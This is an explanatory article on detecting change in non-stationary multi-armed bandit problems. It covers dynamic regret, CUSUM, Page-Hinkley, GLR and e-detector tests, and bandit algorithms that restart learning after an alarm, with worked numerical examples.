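# Detecting Change and Restarting Learning in Agents That Face a Changing World

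## Why does a learning agent need to notice change?

A learning agent is a program that chooses actions, observes the results and uses them to choose better. The standard theory of such agents assumes that the world stays the same while they learn, so old observations remain as valid as new ones. If the world changes, some of the old observations no longer describe it, and the standard method has no way to identify which ones. One remedy is change detection, in which a statistical test compares recent data with older data as the agent learns. When the two differ by enough, the test raises an alarm, and the agent discards or discounts what it learned before. Researchers have built such tests into agents that choose repeatedly among a few options, agents that move through an environment with many states, and classifiers that label a stream of incoming data.

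### The multi-armed bandit

The multi-armed bandit is the simplest setting that shows the problem. William R. Thompson introduced it in 1933 with medical trials in mind. He objected to running a trial without moving patients between treatments as a drug came to look better or worse. The name dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush had people choose between the two levers of a purpose-built gambling machine, a "two-armed" version of the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. *Bandit Algorithms*, by Lattimore and Szepesvári, recounts this history and lists news recommendation, pricing and ad placement among the present uses.

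In each of T rounds, the agent picks one of K actions, called arms, and receives a random reward between 0 and 1. Each arm has a mean reward that the agent does not know, and pulling one arm reveals nothing about the others. The agent tries to maximize its total reward.

Lattimore and Szepesvári give an example in which a player has pulled each of two levers five times and has ten pulls left. The left lever has paid 4 dollars per pull on average and the right 2. The left looks better, but the whole difference comes from one extra 10-dollar payout. If the player only pulls the left lever from then on, they may miss a better one, but testing the right lever loses money if it really is worse. Bandit theory is mostly about how to balance exploiting the option that looks best with exploring the rest.

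### Why certainty grows

The agent estimates an arm's mean by the sample mean, the average of the rewards it has drawn from that arm. How far off can this be? Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer. If n rewards are independent, lie between 0 and 1 and all have the same mean μ, then their average $\bar{X}_n$ satisfies

$$\Pr(|\bar{X}_n - \mu| \ge \epsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives a 95% confidence interval of about $1.36/\sqrt{n}$ either side of the sample mean. That is 0.14 after 100 pulls and 0.014 after 10,000, so a hundred times as much data makes the interval ten times narrower. Bandit algorithms usually take a somewhat wider interval so that the guarantee holds over many rounds of checking. *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) uses $\sqrt{3\ln t/(2n)}$ either side at round t, which still shrinks with the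 square root of the number of pulls, apart from the slowly growing logarithm.

For a single arm, this interval is the agent's confidence set, meaning the values the agent still treats as possible given its data. In richer problems, the set contains whole models of the environment and shrinks in much the same way. Shrinking is useful because once the interval for one arm lies wholly above the interval for another, the agent can mostly stop trying the worse one.

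The condition that all pulls have the same mean is important. If the mean changes halfway through, the sample mean still settles, but on the average of the arm's means over those pulls, and the agent needs the current mean. The width of the confidence interval doesn't reveal the change either, because its formula includes the number of pulls but not whether their rewards agree. For the same number of pulls, the agent therefore reports the same precision whether or not the mean has changed.

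### An arm that gets worse after 10,000 pulls

Suppose an agent with two arms has pulled arm A 10,000 times and found a mean reward of 0.6, with an interval of about 0.01 either side. It also knows that arm B's mean is 0.5. Then A's mean drops to 0.3, B's stays the same, and the agent keeps playing whichever arm has the higher running mean.

After m more pulls, A's running mean is

$$\frac{6000 + 0.3m}{10000 + m}.$$

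A thousand pulls after the drop, the agent's estimate of A's mean reward is still 0.573. It takes 5,000 pulls to fall to 0.5, the level at which the agent switches to B. Each of those pulls earns 0.2 less than B would on average, so the agent loses 1,000 units of reward. Throughout, the confidence interval extends only about 0.01 on either side of the estimate, far from A's new mean of 0.3.

If the agent keeps pulling, the interval stays wrong for much longer than that. After N pulls in total, the error in the running mean is 3000/N, and the half-width of the interval is $1.36/\sqrt{N}$. The error shrinks faster, but it is so much larger at first that the interval does not contain the true value again until N is nearly five million.

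Yet the last 100 pulls are enough to reveal the drop. On their own they would average about 0.3, give or take 0.14, which rules out 0.6. The running mean hides the drop because it averages those pulls with 10,000 old ones. *NCCL-BOT* (2026), which uses a bandit to choose how processors exchange data during a computing job, also notes that plain means react to a switch only once new samples dilute the old ones. In such jobs, a change in network congestion or another job sharing the machines can make a poor arm the best one mid-run.

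Exploration only partly solves this problem. Many bandit algorithms play the arm whose interval has the highest upper end, which favors arms that have been tried less. An agent using one would start mixing in pulls of B soon after the drop. But with the intervals above, it would still have spent about 4,800 pulls on A by the time it had pulled B 10,000 times. It would waste almost as many pulls as an agent that doesn't explore, spread over more rounds.

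Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, show how bad this can get with a single change. They use "belief inertia" for the way in which old observations fix an ordering of the arms that only a lot of new evidence can reverse. They prove worst-case losses for three classical rules:

- A rule that tries each arm a set number of times and then plays the winner for ever can lose at least half a unit of reward per round, averaged over the run, when there are two arms.
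- A rule that plays the arm with the highest running mean, except for a fixed share of random trials, can lose at least T/8, whatever the share.
- The rule that plays the arm whose interval reaches highest can lose more than 0.15T with two arms, once the run is longer than about 400 rounds.

The last bound comes from a case in which both arms give zero reward for a long stretch, so the agent pulls them equally often and their intervals become narrow and identical. Then arm 1 begins to give a reward of 1 and arm 2 a much smaller one. If the agent happens to pull arm 2 first after the change, that small reward raises the top of arm 2's interval just above that of arm 1. The agent then plays arm 2 until the end and never finds out that arm 1 improved far more. These are worst cases, in which rewards have no noise and the change comes at the most damaging moment, so they bound the harm but are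 a poor guide to a typical run.

When the arm in use gets worse, the agent keeps collecting evidence of the decline, but when a neglected arm gets better, there may be no evidence at all. Suppose that in the same example A had stayed at 0.6 and B had risen from 0.5 to 0.9. An agent that had settled on A would pull B rarely or never, so it might have no data from which to detect the change. In a stable world, good agents keep their total loss over T steps to the order of log T. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, prove that in some world with abrupt changes, any such agent must lose at least on the order of T/log T, which is nearly proportional to the length of the run. To keep its loss so low in the stable world, the agent must pull inferior arms very seldom, so it can miss an improvement in one of them. Agents therefore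 need forced exploration, which means scheduled trials of actions they would not otherwise choose.

### Dynamic regret

"Loss" so far has meant the gap between the agent and a player who always knows the currently best arm. The name for this is dynamic regret. If $\mu_{i,t}$ is the mean of arm i in round t and $A_t$ is the arm that the agent plays, it is

$$R_T = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\max_i \mu_{i,t} - \mu_{A_t,t}\right)\right].$$

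An older benchmark, static regret, compares the agent with the best single arm in hindsight, which can be too lenient in a changing world. If the example runs for 20,000 rounds and the drop comes after 10,000, the agent earns 6,000 before the drop, 1,500 while it keeps playing A and 2,500 after switching to B, for a total of 10,000. Its static regret is zero, because playing B throughout also earns 10,000 and playing A throughout earns 9,000. A player who switched at the right moment would have earned 11,000, so the agent's dynamic regret is 1,000. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, point out that the gap between the two benchmarks can grow in proportion to T, so a small static regret does not guarantee a small dynamic regret.

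### Abrupt change and drift

Most theoretical work assumes one of two models of change. In the piecewise-stationary model, the reward distributions stay constant for a while, jump at an unknown moment called a change-point, and then stay constant again. The drop in arm A is one change-point. In the drift model, the distributions change gradually over many steps.

Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, give everyday reasons to expect change: patients adapt to a treatment, devices join or leave a radio network, and an item's popularity follows trends. Each of these could plausibly happen suddenly or slowly. *Adaptive Requesting in Decentralized Edge Networks via Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) includes both kinds of change in one model, with abrupt changes interrupting periods of gradual change.

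Counting change-points makes little sense under drift, where every step is a small change. Besbes and colleagues instead add up the largest change in any arm's mean at each step and require that the total over the run not exceed a variation budget V. The sudden fall in arm A's mean from 0.6 to 0.3 uses 0.3 of this budget, and so does a steady decline from 0.6 to 0.3 over 10,000 rounds.

The agent loses about 1,170 in total during and after the slide, somewhat more than after the sudden drop, although A's mean never moves by more than 0.00003 in a single round. A falls below B a third of the way down, after about 3,300 rounds. When the slide ends, A's running mean is still 0.525, and the agent needs another 2,500 pulls before it switches. Besbes and colleagues prove a limit on how well any agent can handle this kind of movement. If the variation budget grows in proportion to T, so does the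 regret of even the best possible agent.

### Forgetting all the time, or on an alarm

Since the trouble comes from old data, every remedy involves forgetting some of it, which makes estimates less precise. An agent that used only its latest 100 pulls of each arm would notice A's drop quickly, but its confidence intervals would always extend at least 0.14 either side, too wide to separate 0.6 from 0.5 reliably. Besbes and colleagues describe this as a tension between remembering and forgetting, because using fewer observations makes an estimate noisier and using more raises the risk that it is out of date.

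Besson and colleagues divide the remedies into two families. Passively adaptive agents forget at a fixed rate whether or not anything has changed, for example by giving each observation less weight as it ages. Actively adaptive agents keep all their data while the world looks stable and forget when a test signals a change, usually by restarting, which means discarding some or all past data and learning again. Their confidence set is small between alarms and wide again after one. They forget only when there seems to be a reason, so over a long stable stretch they can be nearly as precise as an agent that never forgets.

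The weakness is that everything now hangs on the alarm, which can go wrong in two ways.

The first error is a false alarm, when the test fires although nothing has changed. In the example, the agent would throw away 10,000 good observations. It would then need roughly 740 new pulls of each arm to separate 0.6 from 0.5 again with intervals that do not overlap. Each pull of B loses 0.1 units of reward on average, so every false alarm loses about 74 units.

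The other error is a missed or late detection. The agent loses 0.2 for each round of delay after A's drop, and if no alarm comes, it again has to wait 5,000 pulls for the running mean to fall. A miss can also make the next test less reliable, because the stored data now mix rewards from before and after the change. *A Near-Optimal Change-Detection Based Algorithm for Piecewise-Stationary Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2019) accounts for this by making its guarantee for each change-point conditional on the detector having caught the earlier ones reasonably well.

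Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, quantify both errors. The false-alarm probability is the probability that the detector raises any alarm during a run in which nothing changes. The latency is the number of steps within which an alarm follows a real change with a chosen high probability. A designer wants both to be small, but reducing one by moving the detector's alarm threshold increases the other. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays true alarms.

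## How do CUSUM and likelihood-ratio tests detect a change?

The last 100 pulls of arm A are enough to reveal its drop from 0.6 to 0.3, but the agent doesn't know to look at those 100. The change could have happened 20 pulls ago, 2,000 pulls ago, or not at all. A change-detection test must check all these possibilities after every new observation. The classical tests come from industrial quality control, where an inspector measures items from a production line and wants to stop the line soon after the product goes bad.

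### Scoring one observation

The easiest case is one in which the agent knows the old distribution $f_0$ and the new distribution $f_1$, and only the time of the change is unknown. It can then score each observation x by the log-likelihood ratio

$$\ell(x) = \log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)},$$

where log is the natural logarithm. The score is positive if x is more probable under the new distribution and negative if it is more probable under the old one.

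Suppose that arm A pays either 0 or 1. A reward of 0 has probability 0.4 before the drop and 0.7 after it, so its score is log(0.7/0.4) = 0.56. The score for a reward of 1 is log(0.3/0.6) = −0.69. A single reward is weak evidence either way, but the average score per pull changes from −0.19 while the mean is 0.6 to +0.18 once the mean is 0.3.

The same switch of sign happens for any two different distributions. After the change, the average score is

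$$D = \mathbb{E}_{f_1}\left[\log\frac{f_1(X)}{f_0(X)}\right],$$

the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old. It measures how easy the two are to tell apart and is zero only if they are the same. Before the change, the average score is minus the divergence taken the other way round, from new to old.

### The CUSUM recursion

Adding up the scores from the beginning would let old data swamp the new, as a running mean does. After 10,000 pulls at 0.6, the total would be about −1,900. If the scores then averaged +0.18 per pull, it would take more than 10,000 further pulls for the total to climb back to zero.

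E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published a solution in 1954. His cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds each score to a running total but never lets the total fall below zero:

$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(X_n)), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

CUSUM raises an alarm the first time its running total $W_n$ reaches a threshold h. Before a change, the scores pull the total down and the reset keeps it near zero. After a change, the total climbs by D per step on average, starting from near zero however long the stable period was.

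The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* derives the CUSUM rule in several ways. One takes the sum of all scores and subtracts the lowest value that sum has reached so far. Another treats every past observation as a possible change-point, adds up the scores from there to the present, and keeps the largest total. CUSUM therefore searches over all possible change times while storing only one number. When the alarm comes, the observation just after the last reset is the best estimate of when the change happened, which helps an agent decide how much data to discard.

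For normally distributed data whose mean moves from $\mu_0$ to $\mu_1$ while the variance σ² stays the same, the score is

$$\ell(x) = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma^2}\left(x - \frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2}\right).$$

An observation is evidence for a change if it is closer to the new mean than to the old one. With $\mu_0 = 0$, $\mu_1 = 1$ and σ = 1, the score is x − 0.5. In the short invented run below, h = 4 and the mean changes at step 5.

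| Step | Observation | Score | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.9 (alarm) |

The high reading at step 3 raises the total a little, and the next observation resets it to zero. After the change, the low reading at step 9 lowers the total by only 0.1 rather than resetting it, because the total already includes evidence from earlier steps. The test raises the alarm on the sixth observation from the new distribution. The last reset was at step 4, so the test correctly estimates that the change happened at step 5.

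### How often it is wrong and how long it takes

If nothing changes, CUSUM runs for an average of at least $e^h$ steps before a false alarm. After a change, it takes about $h/D$ steps on average to raise an alarm, because its total has to climb to the threshold $h$ at a rate of $D$.

For normal data, D is half the square of the shift, with the shift measured in standard deviations, so a shift of 0.5 gives D = 0.125. A threshold of 9.2 keeps the mean time to a false alarm above about 10,000 steps, and the delay is 9.2/0.125, or about 74 steps. The older Shewhart chart judges each observation on its own instead of adding up small pieces of evidence. If it were set to allow one false alarm per 10,000 steps, it would need about 1,550 steps on average to detect the same shift.

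Raising the threshold h from 9.2 to 11.5 multiplies the guaranteed time between false alarms by ten and adds only 18 steps to the delay. The size of the shift affects the delay much more, because D depends on its square. With h = 9.2, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,840 steps to detect. These delays assume that the mean jumps and then stays constant. A gradually changing mean needs a separate calculation, as does deciding whether a higher threshold is worth the longer delay.

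The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms with one simulated sequence whose mean rises by 0.1 standard deviations at step 500. CUSUM with a threshold of h = 2 raised the alarm 60 samples after the change. With h = 1 it would have detected the change sooner, but it would also have raised a false alarm at step 112. A delay of 60 was lucky for so small a shift, and a threshold of 2 guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least $e^2 \approx 7.4$ samples.

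Where does $e^h$ come from? The easiest way to see it is through a close relative of CUSUM, the Shiryaev-Roberts test. Where CUSUM keeps the best-scoring change time, this test adds up the likelihood ratios for all of them. Its statistic starts at zero and also has a simple recursion. If $L_n$ is the likelihood ratio $f_1/f_0$ for observation n, then

$$S_n = L_n\,(1 + S_{n-1}).$$

The statistic S is the sum of the likelihood ratios for all possible change points. While the data come from $f_0$, the ratio $f_1/f_0$ averages 1, so S grows by 1 per step on average and its average after n steps is n. If a test stops when S reaches $e^h$, the average number of steps until then equals the average value of S at the stop, which is at least $e^h$. CUSUM uses the largest of these likelihood ratios, which can't exceed their sum, so CUSUM with threshold h never stops sooner than this test and also runs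 for at least $e^h$ steps on average.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, asked which test has the shortest delay among all those whose false alarms are equally rare. He measured each test's delay as its average when the change comes at the worst possible time and after the worst possible run of earlier data. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that comes when the total is at zero. Lorden showed that CUSUM is optimal in the limit as false alarms become very rare. No test can then have a worst-case delay shorter than about log(γ)/D, where γ is the required mean time to a false alarm, and CUSUM with h = log γ achieves this delay.

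Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that Page's test is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure at every false-alarm level, not only in the limit. Strictly, the result is for a variant in which the total can be negative for one step before the next score starts again from zero.

These results assume that the observations are independent, the tester knows both distributions, and the data can go on forever. *Optimal Sequential Tests for Monitoring Changes* (2019) drops the last assumption. In simulations with only 60 observations, other tests beat CUSUM on Lorden's measure. For a learning agent, the most serious problem is usually the assumption that it knows both distributions.

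### When the agent does not know the new mean

To use CUSUM on arm A, the agent would have to know both that the arm's mean was 0.6 and that it would fall to 0.3. In practice, a designer has to guess the size of the change. *Change Detection Algorithms* suggests using the smallest change that matters, the most likely one, or the one that would do the most harm if missed. CUSUM is optimal only for changes of the chosen size. To detect both rises and falls, the designer runs two CUSUMs side by side, one for each direction.

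Overestimating the size of the shift can make the test miss it. Suppose the designer tunes the test for a shift of 0.5 standard deviations and the actual shift is 0.2. The new observations are still closer on average to the old mean than to the assumed new one, so the average score is −0.025 per step. The total keeps falling back to zero, and an alarm comes only by chance. Underestimating the shift does much less harm. If the actual shift is one standard deviation, the same test takes about 25 steps to detect it, compared with 18 for a test tuned to the correct size.

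CUSUM also needs an estimate of the old mean. CUSUM-UCB, a bandit algorithm from 2018, computes it from the first M rewards of each arm. As Besson and colleagues point out, the designer then has to choose the threshold and the smallest drift to look for, as well as M.

The Page-Hinkley test is a popular shortcut. It keeps CUSUM's form, the sum minus its lowest value so far, but replaces the known old mean with the running average of the data. To detect a drop, the test adds up

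$$m_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(\bar{X}_i - X_i - \epsilon),$$

where $\bar{X}_i$ is the average of the first i observations and ε is a tolerance for small movements. It raises an alarm when $m_n$ exceeds its own past minimum by a threshold λ. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 20, each pull of arm A after the drop adds about 0.2, so the alarm comes after about 100 pulls. The designer still has to choose ε and λ. The running average is also a moving reference, meaning that it absorbs some of the new data, which matters more when change is gradual. Adapt-EvE, an early bandit algorithm of 2006, used this test to decide when its estimates were out of date, but came with no theoretical guarantee.

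### The generalized likelihood ratio test

The generalized likelihood ratio test, or GLR, avoids guessing by estimating everything from the data. After n observations, it splits the sequence at every possible point s. For each split, it compares two explanations: one mean for the whole sequence, or one mean for the first s observations and another for the rest. In each case it uses the means that fit best, which are just the sample averages. For rewards between 0 and 1, the statistic is

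$$G_n = \max_{1\le s<n}\left[\, s\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{1:s},\hat\mu_{1:n}) + (n-s)\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{s+1:n},\hat\mu_{1:n})\,\right],$$

where $\hat\mu_{a:b}$ is the average of observations a to b and kl(x, y) is the divergence between a coin that comes up heads with probability x and one with probability y:

$$\mathrm{kl}(x,y) = x\log\frac{x}{y} + (1-x)\log\frac{1-x}{1-y}.$$

The test raises an alarm when $G_n$ reaches a threshold that rises slowly with n, since longer sequences offer more splits and so more chances of a false alarm. Besson and colleagues recommend

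$$\log\left(\frac{n^{1.5}}{\delta}\right),$$

where δ is the probability of a false alarm that the designer will accept.

After its drop, arm A has 10,000 old rewards averaging 0.6 and m new ones averaging 0.3. With δ = 0.01, the threshold is about 18.4. If the rewards match their averages exactly, the statistic at the correct split is 18.2 after 100 new pulls and passes the threshold two pulls later. Random variation would shift the detection time by about 30 pulls either way. The agent's running mean is still 0.597 then. The agent loses about 20 units of reward during the delay, compared with 1,000 if it waited for the running mean to fall below 0.5.

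The threshold in this example comes from simulations. Besson and colleagues prove their false-alarm guarantee for a larger threshold, which they consider a bit conservative. By the approximation they quote, it is about 55 here and would lengthen the delay to roughly 310 pulls. They also cite an earlier proof by Maillard for a version of the test that replaces kl(x, y) with the squared difference $2(x-y)^2$. Its threshold is almost exactly the simple one, $\log(3n^{1.5}/\delta)$ plus a tiny correction, and would give a delay of about 110 pulls in the example.

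The test also needs enough data before the change. When the test uses squared differences, the statistic at split s simplifies to

$$\frac{s(n-s)}{n}\cdot 2\,(\hat\mu_{1:s}-\hat\mu_{s+1:n})^2.$$

The fraction is always smaller than the shorter of the two segments. If arm A had dropped after only 50 pulls, the statistic at that split would settle at about 9 however long the agent kept pulling, while the threshold would be above 11 after 100 pulls. The test would probably never raise an alarm. Missing the change does little harm in this example, because new rewards would dilute the 50 old ones and bring the running mean below 0.5 after 25 more pulls. A missed change does more harm when it is small and the old data are too few to detect it but enough to mislead the agent.

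GLR's other drawback is that it takes more computation. CUSUM updates one number per step, whereas GLR rechecks every split, so its work per step grows with the amount of data. Besson and colleagues suggest checking only some of the splits, and only at some of the steps. Fewer checks mean fewer chances of a false alarm, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds. Detection can take slightly longer, but the effect on regret was negligible in their experiments.

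The Shiryaev-Roberts test also has a generalized version. It exponentiates the GLR expression in the brackets above for each split, then sums the results instead of keeping the largest, so it combines evidence spread over neighboring splits.

### Why a learner needs a guarantee for the whole run

A production line can tolerate a false alarm every 10,000 items, but a single false alarm can make a learning agent throw away everything it knows. For a run of known length, the probability of at least one false alarm therefore matters more than the average time between them. If false alarms arrive at a steady average rate of one per 10,000 steps, a run of 10,000 steps has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a run of 100,000 steps is almost certain to. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, note that any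 CUSUM with a constant threshold has this problem, because its mean time to a false alarm is finite and so the probability of a false alarm goes to 1 as the run gets longer.

A change detector can be designed to have the shortest possible latency while keeping the probability of a false alarm in a run of T steps at most $\delta_F$. Latency here is the number of steps after a change within which the detector must raise an alarm, except with probability at most $\delta_D$, no matter when the change occurs.

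CUSUM can meet the false-alarm requirement if its threshold rises over time:

$$h_n = \log\left(\zeta(r)\,\frac{n^r}{\delta_F}\right),$$

where r is any number above 1 and $\zeta(r) = \sum_{k\ge1} k^{-r}$. The reasoning is like sharing out a budget. CUSUM's total is the best score over all starting points k. For any one starting point, the likelihood ratio has an average of 1 for as long as nothing changes, and a result known as Ville's inequality says that such a quantity has a probability of at most 1/x of ever reaching x. The rising threshold gives starting point k a false-alarm probability of at most $\delta_F/(\zeta(r)k^r)$, and these add up to at most $\delta_F$ over all k. The agent doesn't need to know how long the run will be.

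This stronger guarantee lengthens the delay. With r = 1.5 and $\delta_F$ = 0.01, the threshold at step 10,000 is 19.4, and a shift of 0.5 standard deviations takes about 155 steps to detect on average, compared with 74 with a constant threshold of 9.2.

How much of that is avoidable? Huang and Veeravalli prove that, for long runs, no test can have a latency much below

$$\frac{\log T + \log(1/\delta_F)}{K}, \qquad K = \log \mathbb{E}_{f_1}\left[\frac{f_1(X)}{f_0(X)}\right].$$

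For normal data, K is twice D. With a shift of 0.5 standard deviations, a run of 10,000 steps and both error probabilities at 0.01, the bound is about 55 steps. The guaranteed latency for CUSUM with the rising threshold is about 400 steps. Both numbers grow in proportion to log T, where T is the length of the run, so making the run 100 times as long increases them by far less than a factor of 100.

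An agent that knows neither mean can use GLR under the same two requirements. Here Huang and Veeravalli assume that the noise is sub-Gaussian, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². Any reward between 0 and 1 qualifies, with σ² = 1/4. Multiplied out, their threshold for GLR is

$$\beta(n,\delta_F) \approx 3.75\log n + 2.5\log(1/\delta_F) + 6\log(1+\log n) + 14.5.$$

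The GLR test guarantees that a change of size Δ is detected within at most $16\sigma^2\beta(T,\delta_F)/\Delta^2$ steps, provided that at least as many observations came before the change. The generalized Shiryaev-Roberts test has similar guarantees with a threshold larger by log n. With this threshold, it never raises an alarm before GLR does, because a sum of n terms is at most n times the largest.

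These guarantees are conservative. For arm A in a run of 20,000 rounds, with both error probabilities at 0.01, GLR's latency guarantee applies only if there are about 3,400 pulls before the drop, and the guaranteed latency is also about 3,400 pulls. If the rewards match their averages, GLR raises its alarm after about 430 pulls with the same threshold, and after about 100 pulls with the threshold from simulations.

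In simulations, latency was well below the proven bound when neither the old nor the new distribution was known. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments*, simulated a shift of one standard deviation 200,000 times for runs of 5,000 to 100,000 steps. Latency grew with the logarithm of T, as the theory predicts. Not knowing the old distribution increased latency more than not knowing the new one. The simulated changes all came after a long stable period, which is the best case for a test that has to learn the old mean.

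Regret proofs for bandits usually use error probabilities far smaller than 0.01. A false alarm or a late detection could spoil the whole run and lose up to T units of reward, so theorists set both probabilities to about 1/T or less. The added delay is modest because the threshold depends only on the logarithm of the probability. For arm A in a run of 20,000 rounds, lowering δ from 0.01 to 1/20,000 raises the delay under the simple GLR threshold from about 100 pulls to about 130. Gerogiannis and colleagues therefore require, for any detector in their bandit framework, that the latency plus the data needed before the change grow no faster than the logarithms of T and of the two inverse error probabilities. GLR and the generalized Shiryaev-Roberts test meet this condition. Setting their thresholds requires a bound on the noise but not knowledge of the means or the size of the change.

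### Tests without a model of the data

The GLR formula is derived for coin flips or normally distributed rewards, though its guarantees also cover other bounded rewards. The proofs assume that observations are independent. Real rewards often aren't, because users influence one another and networks stay congested for a while.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, generalize CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts to data for which nobody can write down a likelihood. Their starting point is the property that gave the $e^h$ bound above. While nothing has changed, the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic has the same average at the time of stopping as the number of steps taken. They define an e-detector as any non-negative statistic M with

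$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

for every rule τ for deciding when to stop, and for every distribution that counts as "no change." A test that raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α then has a mean time to a false alarm of at least 1/α, by the same argument as before.

The parts from which they build it are e-processes, which one can think of as the wealth of a gambler betting that a change has happened. The gambler starts with 1 unit at some time k. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds 1. To test whether arm A's mean has fallen below 0.6, the gambler can multiply their wealth after each reward x by

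$$1 + \lambda(0.6 - x),$$

where λ is the size of the bet and lies between 0 and 2.5, so that wealth can't become negative. This factor has an average of at most 1 as long as the expected reward, given everything seen so far, is at least 0.6. The rewards need not be independent or come from the same distribution. An e-detector adds up the wealth of gamblers who start at each successive step, or takes the largest.

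With the right bet size, the test is as fast as CUSUM. For rewards of 0 and 1 with a true new mean of 0.3, λ = 1.25 gives exactly the likelihood ratio, so the logarithm of wealth grows by an average of 0.18 per pull and passes 9.2 after about 50 pulls. A smaller bet of λ = 0.5 takes about 79 pulls. Since the agent doesn't know the new mean, Shin and colleagues average over many bet sizes, and the average is still an e-detector. The review *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that the number of bets a mixture needs depends on the threshold and on how clearly the old and new distributions differ.

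Shin and colleagues tested their method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, using the difference between the team's score and its opponent's in each game from the 2010–11 season to 2017–18. They counted an average difference of −1 or below as no change and looked for an average above +1. Their only other assumption was that no game would end with a difference of more than 80 points. They set the test to run for at least 1,000 games on average, or more than ten seasons, before a false alarm. The alarm came during 2014–15, the season LeBron James returned to the team. The test needed few assumptions, but one team with one well-known change provides little evidence about typical delays.

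E-detectors have two limits in a bandit problem. Shin and colleagues control the mean time to a false alarm, but a learner needs a guarantee for the whole run. The budget argument provides one, because Ville's inequality also holds for e-processes, so a CUSUM-style e-detector can use the same rising threshold as CUSUM. The second limit is harder to fix because the test needs the old mean. The gambler above has to know that "no change" means a mean of at least 0.6, but a bandit has to learn this from its own data.

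Confidence sequences avoid this problem. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, that with a chosen probability all contain the true mean, so the agent can check them any number of times. Besson and colleagues describe a test that computes such an interval for the data on each side of every split and raises an alarm as soon as the two intervals for any split don't overlap. It requires only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and neither mean has to be known in advance. It detects changes more slowly than GLR because it adds the uncertainties of the two sides. If the designer sets each interval's width with the same 18.4 used for GLR above, the test takes about 127 pulls to detect arm A's drop instead of 102.

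## How do bandit algorithms restart when a change is detected?

In the running example, a GLR test raises an alarm about 100 pulls after arm A's mean drops, and the agent can then discard all its data and start again. Changes in arms it isn't playing are harder to detect, because a detector can only test arms that the agent pulls.

### Four algorithms that restart

Researchers developed this approach through four algorithms between 2006 and 2019. Each combines a detector with a base learner, the bandit algorithm that makes the ordinary choices. The base learner is either UCB (upper confidence bound), which plays the arm whose confidence interval has the highest upper bound, or klUCB, a variant that uses the kl divergence to compute tighter intervals.

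| Algorithm | Detector | What the designer must supply | Forced exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt-EvE | Page-Hinkley | Tolerance and threshold | None |
| CUSUM-UCB | Two CUSUMs per arm | Smallest change to detect, number of changes, length of run | A random arm, with a fixed probability in each round |
| M-UCB | Difference between two halves of a window | Window length (which depends on the smallest change), number of changes, length of run | Each arm in turn, for a fixed share of rounds |
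| GLR-klUCB | GLR | Length of run, false-alarm probability | Each arm in turn, for a share that rises after each alarm |

CUSUM-UCB first appeared in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (2017), which also gave the first regret bound for a UCB algorithm that restarts after an alarm. The proof assumes that rewards are 0 or 1 and that the designer knows a lower limit on the size of a change. Besson and colleagues later found mistakes in the proof. It applies Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a fixed number of observations, to a random number of them.

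The same 2017 paper also tested a version that uses the Page-Hinkley test instead of CUSUM. In one simulated environment with random changes, this version's regret grew roughly as $T^{0.69}$, compared with $T^{0.72}$ for CUSUM-UCB and between $T^{0.83}$ and $T^{0.92}$ for five other algorithms. There is no regret bound for the Page-Hinkley version.

*Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (Cao, Wen and colleagues, 2018) replaces CUSUM with a simpler test. Its algorithm, M-UCB, keeps the last w rewards from each arm and adds up the older half and the newer half separately. If the two sums for any arm differ by more than a threshold b, it restarts all the arms. The test makes no assumption about the old or new mean, but its window length limits which changes it can detect.

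In a run of 20,000 rounds with two arms, arm A's mean reward drops from 0.6 to 0.3. With a window of 800 pulls, the recommended threshold $b = \sqrt{w\log(2KT^2)/2}$ is about 92. Each pull after the drop adds 0.3 to the difference on average, so the alarm comes after about 307 pulls. With a window of 200 pulls, the threshold is 46, but the difference averages at most 30, when the drop falls exactly in the middle of the window, so the test would usually miss the drop.

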